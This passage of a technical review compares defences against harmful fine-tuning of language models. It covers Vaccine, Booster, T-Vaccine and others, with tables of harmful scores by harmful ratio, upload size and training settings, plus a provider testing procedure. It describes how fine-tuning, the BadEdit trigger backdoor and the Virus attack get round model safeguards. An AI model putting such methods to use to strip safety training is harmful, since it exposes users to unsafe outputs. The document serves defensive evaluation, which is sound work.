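#### Tuning each method fairly

A rival defence can look weak if a researcher runs it with settings chosen for another model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* reduced this problem by testing eight perturbation intensities for Vaccine, from 0.1 to 200, and 16 combinations of settings for Booster. The best intensity for Vaccine was ρ = 20, ten times the value in its public example. The best combination for Booster was a simulated step of 0.02 with λ = 10, compared with the defaults of 0.1 and 5.

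Even after this search, Booster was no better than SFT in most of those tests. The attacker controlled all the weights, so the result doesn't contradict Nguyen and colleagues' result, but it shows that a ranking of defences under one threat model may not hold under another.

Hossain and colleagues tuned the attack instead. For each pair of model and attack, they searched over 40 training configurations and reported the most harmful result that kept the model's loss of ability within their limit. Their 21 models included five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of them trained with TAR. They used the weights that TAR's developers had released, so a poor reimplementation could not have weakened TAR. Every model, defended or not, reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under at least one attack.

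These attackers had full access to the weights, but the toolkit is still useful to a provider because it includes both T-Vaccine and Booster. To compare the two defences under service conditions, the provider would have to mix harmful examples with ordinary customer data and keep the training settings fixed.

#### A test on newer models

The newer models in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison date from 2024. Li and colleagues tested Vaccine and RepNoise on more recent models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, but against a different attack, BadEdit, which changes weights directly so that a trigger word makes the model give a chosen label.

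On SST2 with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the trigger worked 20.7% of the time without a defence, 40.0% after Vaccine and 4.5% after RepNoise, but both defended models classified only about half the sentences correctly, no better than guessing. On Qwen3-4B, which still classified at least 82% of sentences correctly, both defences lowered the trigger's success rate, from 10.9% to 3.6% with Vaccine and to 4.9% with RepNoise. The attack involves no harmful customer data, so these results don't show which method better withstands harmful fine-tuning.

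### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

- **Starting model and data.** Each method should start from the same model and use the same alignment examples. If one method also needs harmful examples, the comparison should state how many and where they came from.
- **Alignment training.** The number of passes, batch size and LoRA design should match, unless a method needs its own values to learn the alignment data.
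- **Tuning effort.** Each method should get a similar computing budget for choosing its settings, using prompts that don't appear in the final test.
- **The attack.** Each model should train on the same customer file with the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of updates. A clean run belongs alongside it.
- **Testing.** The prompts, answer-generation settings and judge should be the same, with no test prompts in the training data. A second judge and the accuracy on the customer's task help to catch misleading scores.
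- **Repeats.** Each method needs at least three full runs with the same set of random seeds, and the researchers should save every judgement for paired tests.

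## How much harmful training each defence withstands

Vaccine, T-Vaccine and Booster all weaken as harmful training increases, but at different rates. At the usual harmful ratio of 0.1, three of four experiments suggest that Vaccine withstands about a fifth to a third more harmful data than ordinary SFT before the model becomes equally unsafe. T-Vaccine withstands about twice as much, and Booster at least twice as much. There is less evidence on longer fine-tuning, higher learning rates and training all the weights, and it is mostly unfavourable.

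### Scores across harmful ratios

Liu and colleagues tested harmful ratios up to 0.4, higher than in the Vaccine, Booster and Antibody experiments. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 SST2 examples each time. These are the harmful scores:

| Harmful ratio p | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 70.66 | 79.44 | 79.84 | 82.24 | 81.04 |
| SFT | 1.00 | 14.37 | 30.94 | 71.89 | 79.24 |
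| RepNoise | 1.80 | 12.97 | 26.55 | 50.90 | 63.27 |
| Vaccine | 1.20 | 9.18 | 23.75 | 45.71 | 59.88 |
| TAR | 0.40 | 11.38 | 19.16 | 35.73 | 53.69 |
| T-Vaccine | 0.80 | 4.39 | 14.97 | 30.34 | 48.30 |

With 100 harmful examples, the SFT model gave unsafe answers to almost a third of the harmful prompts. With 200, it did so for almost three quarters. At 400, its score was within two points of that of a model with no safety alignment. The T-Vaccine model kept some of its safety at 400 but still answered almost half of the prompts unsafely. Its task accuracy stayed between 91.4% and 92.4% throughout, so the loss of safety could not be detected from accuracy.

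A defence's lead depends heavily on the harmful ratio. T-Vaccine led SFT by 10.0 points at p = 0.05, 41.6 at p = 0.2 and 30.9 at p = 0.4. The lead is small at p = 0.05 because neither model has been damaged much, and it shrinks at p = 0.4 because the SFT model has almost no safety left to lose. The ranking of defences can also change. Vaccine scored 2.2 points below TAR at p = 0.05, a gap that could be chance, but 10.0 points above it at p = 0.2.

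### How much extra harmful data a defence buys

A provider can compare defences by asking how much more harmful data each one takes to reach the same harmful score. The SFT model scored 30.94 at p = 0.1. Vaccine scored 23.75 at p = 0.1 and 45.71 at p = 0.2, so it reached 30.94 somewhere in between. Assuming a straight line between the two measurements, the equivalent harmful ratio is

0.1 + 0.1 × (30.94 − 23.75)/(45.71 − 23.75) = 0.133.

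Vaccine therefore withstood about 133 harmful examples where SFT withstood 100. For T-Vaccine, the same calculation between p = 0.2 and p = 0.4 gives

0.2 + 0.2 × (30.94 − 30.34)/(48.30 − 30.34) = 0.207.

The table repeats the calculation for four sets of experiments. Each entry is the harmful ratio at which the defended model became as unsafe as SFT was at p = 0.1.

| Experiments | Task | RepNoise | Vaccine | TAR | T-Vaccine | Booster |
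|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Vaccine paper | SST2 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.21 | – |
| Booster paper | SST2 | 0.11 | 0.12 | – | – | above 0.20 |
| Antibody paper | GSM8K | – | 0.12 | – | – | above 0.25 |
| Vaccine paper | SST2 | – | 0.18 | – | – | – |

Booster's entries are lower limits because its score never reached the SFT level within the range tested. Starting the comparison from less harmful data gives a definite figure. In the Booster paper, the SFT model scored 21.9 at p = 0.05, and the Booster model would have reached that score at about p = 0.18, with 3.7 times as much harmful data.

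These figures are rough. Scores in the Booster paper suggest that the SFT score of 30.94 could vary by 3.5 points between training runs. If so, Vaccine's equivalent ratio in the T-Vaccine experiments could be from 0.12 to 0.15, and T-Vaccine's from 0.18 to 0.25. Errors in the defended models' own scores would widen both ranges. Booster and T-Vaccine probably have a real advantage over SFT, but Vaccine's could be close to zero.

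#### A lower start or a slower rise

Vaccine's high figure in its own paper has a different explanation. These are the harmful scores that Huang and colleagues reported there:

| Harmful ratio p | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.6 | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 60.0 |
| Vaccine | 42.4 | 42.2 | 42.8 | 48.2 | 56.6 |
| Vaccine's lead | 6.2 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| EWC | 50.6 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 50.6 |

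Between clean data and p = 0.2, Vaccine's score rose by 14.2 points and SFT's by 11.4. Vaccine's advantage in these experiments was therefore its lower starting score. Its score held almost steady up to p = 0.05, then rose faster than SFT's, shrinking its lead from 9.8 points to 3.4.

The equivalent ratio compares final scores, so it doesn't account for this difference. A provider can correct for it by comparing how far each score rises above its value after clean fine-tuning. SFT's score rose by 6.6 points at p = 0.1, and Vaccine's rose by the same amount at about p = 0.11, so on this measure Vaccine withstood only about 10% more harmful data. The correction barely changes the T-Vaccine paper's result, because SFT and Vaccine had almost the same score after clean fine-tuning in that paper.

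Nguyen and colleagues also found that Vaccine's advantage disappeared as the harmful ratio grew. In their GSM8K tests, Vaccine scored 3.5 points below SFT at p = 0.05 and 2.5 below at p = 0.1. From p = 0.15 onwards the two were about level, and at p = 0.25 Vaccine scored 29.3 and SFT 27.9. Booster scored 13.5 at that ratio, but its score rose faster with each extra 50 harmful examples, by 0.4, 1.2, 2.2, 4.0 and 4.4 points.

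EWC, which penalises changes to important weights during the customer's fine-tuning, had a harmful score of 50.6 at every ratio, so it did worse than Vaccine in mild attacks and better at p = 0.2. However, EWC's accuracy for the customer fell from 88.6% to 80.6%, while Vaccine's rose from 92.6% to 95.0%.

### When the customer uploads more data

The damage depends on more than the harmful ratio. In the next table, the ratio stays fixed while the upload grows. Every run makes 20 passes over the data, so a larger upload also means more weight updates.

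| Uploaded examples | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vaccine paper, p = 0.05** | | | | | |
| SFT | 49.6 | 52.8 | 54.6 | 57.6 | 61.4 |
| Vaccine | 41.4 | 42.8 | 48.6 | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| **Booster paper, p = 0.1** | | | | | |
| SFT | 13.6 | 33.7 | 63.9 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| RepNoise | 13.3 | 32.1 | 58.2 | 68.6 | 73.1 |
| Vaccine | 4.5 | 28.3 | 53.6 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| Lisa | 10.6 | 23.7 | 33.5 | 46.7 | 51.5 |
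| Booster | 3.8 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 33.6 | 50.9 |

In the Booster paper's tests, Vaccine had almost no advantage over SFT at 2,500 fine-tuning examples, with a harmful score only 1.5 points lower. Booster did much better and roughly doubled the amount of data the model could withstand, since it was as unsafe with 2,000 examples as SFT was with 1,000. But at 2,500 examples, half of Booster's answers to harmful prompts were unsafe, compared with one in twelve at the default size of 1,000.

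Lisa, which keeps training on safe examples during the customer's fine-tuning job, started well behind Booster but had almost caught up by 2,500 examples. Lisa also gained on Booster as the harmful ratio rose in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. Its score was slightly higher than Booster's at p = 0.1 (3.8 to 2.9) but clearly lower at p = 0.25 (8.2 to 13.5). A defence that stays active during fine-tuning seems to have an advantage when there is more harmful training.

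#### The same number of harmful examples in a larger file

The two sets of results in the Booster paper let readers separate the number of harmful examples from their share of the file. An upload of 1,000 examples at p = 0.2 contains 200 harmful ones, as does an upload of 2,000 at p = 0.1.

| Harmful examples | Upload | SFT | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 13.6 | 13.3 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
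| 50 | 1,000 | 21.9 | 20.7 | 12.1 | 4.8 |
| 150 | 1,000 | 49.3 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| 150 | 1,500 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 20.1 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 61.7 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 25.5 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 74.0 | 68.6 | 66.7 | 33.6 |

In all twelve comparisons, the model fine-tuned on the larger file was less safe, even though a smaller share of that file was harmful. This is probably because the larger file leads to more weight updates. A provider therefore needs to limit the number of examples and updates as well as the harmful ratio.

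The share of harmful examples still matters in some conditions. In the Vaccine experiments, ten harmful examples among 1,000 raised the SFT score by only 1.2 points and left Vaccine's almost unchanged. Qi and colleagues broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten harmful examples alone. After the wholly harmful attack in the VaccineBooster study, none of the defended models refused more than half of the test prompts. These experiments used different models and training settings, so they don't show how much of the difference came from the missing benign data.

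### More steps, higher learning rates and all the weights

Most of the published tests vary only the harmful ratio or the upload size, the easiest parts of the attack budget to change. Liu and colleagues tested T-Vaccine at several harmful ratios, but with a single upload size, number of passes and learning rate.

Huang and colleagues tracked the harmful score over 2,000 steps of their default attack on SST2. Booster's score rose little over the run, while SFT's was high and apparently still growing when training ended. The run doesn't show where Booster's score would have settled with more training.

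Nguyen and colleagues tested Booster on GSM8K at p = 0.2. Increasing the customer's fine-tuning from 10 passes to 100 (from about 630 weight updates to 6,300 at their batch size of 16) raised Booster's harmful score substantially. The score also rose rapidly at higher learning rates. Their own defence, Antibody, withstood both changes better, but it also acts during the customer's fine-tuning. They describe the safety from alignment-stage methods as static and warn that it may not withstand many steps or large learning rates.

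Other researchers had raised the same concern about earlier defences. Huang and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that TAR and RepNoise fail in some "corner attack cases". One is *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which Qi, Wei and colleagues published in December 2024. The other was led by Domenic Rosati, who had also led the development of RepNoise. Nguyen and colleagues cite the durability study for the broader point that a defence may work only with certain fine-tuning settings.

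A customer who can change the number of passes or the learning rate can leave the range in which a defence was tested without an unusual attack, so the phrase "corner cases" understates the problem for a provider. If the provider fixes those settings, the customer can't reach many of the conditions that broke these defences.

The defences do worse when the attacker trains all the weights instead of a LoRA adaptor. Booster then had no consistent advantage over SFT in the PATCHER experiments, and Hossain and colleagues broke every defended model they tested this way. These results apply directly to a company that releases its weights, but to a fine-tuning service only if it trains all the weights on customer data. For such a service, the LoRA results are weak evidence about safety.

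Li and colleagues list "configuration-robust defense", a defence that holds across training settings, among the field's open problems. Liu and colleagues call existing alignment-stage defences too fragile and say the reasons remain "under-explored".

### Why the protection gives way

The methods' objectives may partly explain this. Vaccine trains the model to keep refusing when its embeddings shift by at most ρ, but fine-tuning can keep shifting them past that limit for as long as it continues.

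Suppose the SFT model refuses a certain prompt until its embeddings have drifted by 2 units in a harmful direction, and Vaccine raises that threshold to 2.6. If every 50 harmful examples add 1 unit of drift, the SFT model fails after 100 examples and the Vaccine model after 130. If a longer run doubles the drift that each example causes, they fail after 50 and 65. Vaccine still withstands 30% more examples than SFT, but both models withstand half as many as before.

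If a defence raised every prompt's threshold by the same factor, it would withstand a constant percentage more harmful data than SFT. The T-Vaccine paper's results roughly fit this pattern. Vaccine withstood 36% more harmful data than SFT when the SFT ratio was 0.05 and 33% more when it was 0.1, while T-Vaccine withstood 94% and 107% more. In the Booster and Antibody experiments, however, Vaccine's advantage fell from about 60% to below 20% over the same range. Raising ρ should increase the thresholds, but it also lowers accuracy on the customer's task.

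Booster has a related limit because it simulates only one short step. Let d be the distance the weights have moved in a harmful direction, s the initial slope of the harmful loss in that direction and k its curvature, which measures how quickly the slope grows. The drop in harmful loss is approximately

sd + ½kd².

Booster mainly reduces s because, at its default step of α = 0.1, the penalty weights the slope by 0.1 and the curvature by only ½ × 0.1² = 0.005. Suppose s = 0.1 and k = 0.02 without the defence, and Booster cuts s to 0.01 without changing k.

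| Distance d | Loss drop, SFT | Loss drop, Booster | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0101 | 0.0011 | 89% |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 82% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 45% |

The benefit is large near the starting point and shrinks as the weights move away from it. By the earlier estimate, one real update has a length of about 0.04. Over 2,000 such updates, the weights would move by about 80 if every update pointed in the same direction, and by 0.04 × √2,000, or about 1.8, if the directions were unrelated. Real training falls between these two cases, so the total movement could be 18 to 800 times the step Booster simulates. Doubling the learning rate doubles both distances.

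Nguyen and colleagues make the same point about any method that flattens the harmful loss. Even if harmful gradients are negligible when fine-tuning begins, small ones can accumulate over many updates. Benign examples might also contribute by moving the weights out of the region that Booster flattened. This can't be the whole reason that larger files did more damage, because the SFT model showed the same effect without any flattening.

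These explanations predict that protection will weaken but not when, so a provider still has to measure how much harmful training a defence withstands. The curvature of a real model's loss changes as its weights change, and Booster's protection lasted much longer than the length of its simulated step would suggest.

### Whether delay is enough

Huang and colleagues answer the criticism about high harmful ratios by arguing that files with such ratios are less common, because a provider can spot them more easily with ordinary screening. This can be consistent with their claim that a filter can hardly remove all the harmful data, since a filter that misses many individual harmful examples can still flag a file with a high proportion of them.

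For example, suppose a filter catches half of harmful examples and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones. A clean file of 1,000 examples would produce about 10 flags, and a file of the same size with p = 0.2 would produce about 108. The provider could easily reject the second file, even though the filter missed 100 of its harmful examples. A file with p = 0.01 would produce about 15 flags, making it hard to distinguish from an ordinary file in a field such as medicine or security, where false alarms are more common.

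Screening would therefore complement an alignment-stage defence by removing the files that overwhelm it, while the defence would reduce the damage from files that pass. At p = 0.05 in the Booster experiments, Booster improved the score from 21.9 with SFT to 4.8.

This reply assumes that a low harmful ratio means little harm and that the filter recognises harmful examples. The results by upload size contradict the first assumption, since at p = 0.1 Booster's score rose from 3.8 to 50.9 as the file grew. The second assumption can fail because some attacks use examples that look innocuous. In 2025, members of the Vaccine team also published an attack called Virus, which they describe as bypassing guardrail moderation. With data like that, the provider can't assume that screening has capped the harmful ratio.

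The increase in the attacker's financial cost, another argument for these defences, is trivial. Qi and colleagues' attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost about $0.20, so a defence that doubled the data requirement would have added about 20 cents. The extra data is also easy to get, because public datasets contain thousands of harmful examples.

Increasing the harmful data or training an attack needs helps when the service limits how much the attacker can use. If a service accepts at most 1,000 examples, fixes the number of passes and rejects files above a certain harmful ratio, doubling the harmful data needed could prevent an attack from succeeding. Without such limits, the attacker can train for longer. Delaying the attack is therefore enough only if the service stops the customer's training before the protection fails.

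Limits on upload size also affect honest customers, who may need large files. Nguyen and colleagues found that on GSM8K, at a fixed harmful ratio, larger uploads improved task accuracy but made the model less safe. On SST2, the Booster model's accuracy was 92.7% with 500 examples and rose only to 94.6% with 2,500. A tight limit would therefore make little difference to a customer with a simple labelling task, but it could noticeably reduce accuracy for one who wants better mathematical reasoning.

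A defence that delays the damage from harmful fine-tuning is easiest to justify when customers mean no harm. Someone who uploads old support conversations without noticing a few harmful answers won't add more data or raise the learning rate to defeat the defence, so protection at low harmful ratios may be enough.

### Testing up to the service's limit

A provider can test its own service with the same reasoning, by finding the largest attack budget at which the model stays acceptably safe and comparing it with what customers can do.

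1. **Write down the largest budget the service allows.** This includes the number of examples, the number of passes, the learning rate, and whether fine-tuning trains an adaptor or all the weights. If customers can continue training an already fine-tuned model, the budget covers all their jobs together. For the harmful ratio, use the highest value that passes the service's own screening in tests. If some attack data passes unnoticed, that value is 1.
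2. **Set the acceptable harmful score in advance.** It should apply to the finished model, with a separate limit on how far the score may rise above that of the clean run. Otherwise a low starting score can hide a rapid loss of safety.
3. **Run the largest budget first.** Set every limit to its maximum at the same time, because larger files, more passes and higher learning rates can reinforce one another. A clear failure here shows that the defence can't protect the whole service.
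4. **Sweep from clean data up to that maximum.** Use at least five budgets, closer together where the score rises quickly, and attack an SFT model in the same way. Don't skip the smaller budgets if the model passes at the maximum. A heavily trained model can score well because it has lost the ability to answer, as happened with one-word replies in the Vaccine experiments.
5. **Stop at the first budget that fails, and rate the defence at the one before it.** Repeat the attack with at least three random seeds and count the worst result. When testing the model it intends to deploy, the provider needs to repeat only the attack, not the alignment.

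The stopping rule should allow for sampling error. Suppose the provider accepts a harmful score of 10% and tests 1,000 prompts. To be about 95% confident that the true score is below 10%, it should accept no more than 85 unsafe answers, because

0.085 + 1.645 × √(0.085 × 0.915/1,000) ≈ 0.0995.

If this rule were applied to the single runs in the Booster paper, Booster would pass with 1,000 examples at p = 0.1, where its score was 8.3. It would fail at p = 0.15, and with 1,500 examples at p = 0.1. Vaccine would pass with 500 examples at p = 0.1 but fail with 1,000 at p = 0.05. SFT would fail every test that included harmful data. The 10% limit is only an illustration, and a commercial provider would probably want a lower one.

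If the rated budget is smaller than the service's maximum, the provider can lower the maximum, improve its screening or add a defence during fine-tuning, then repeat the sweep. The sweep takes little compute for a model of this size. In the Booster experiments, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took 0.10 hours, so 30 runs at that upload size, covering five budgets, two models and three seeds, would take about three hours. Larger files and longer runs would take proportionally more time.
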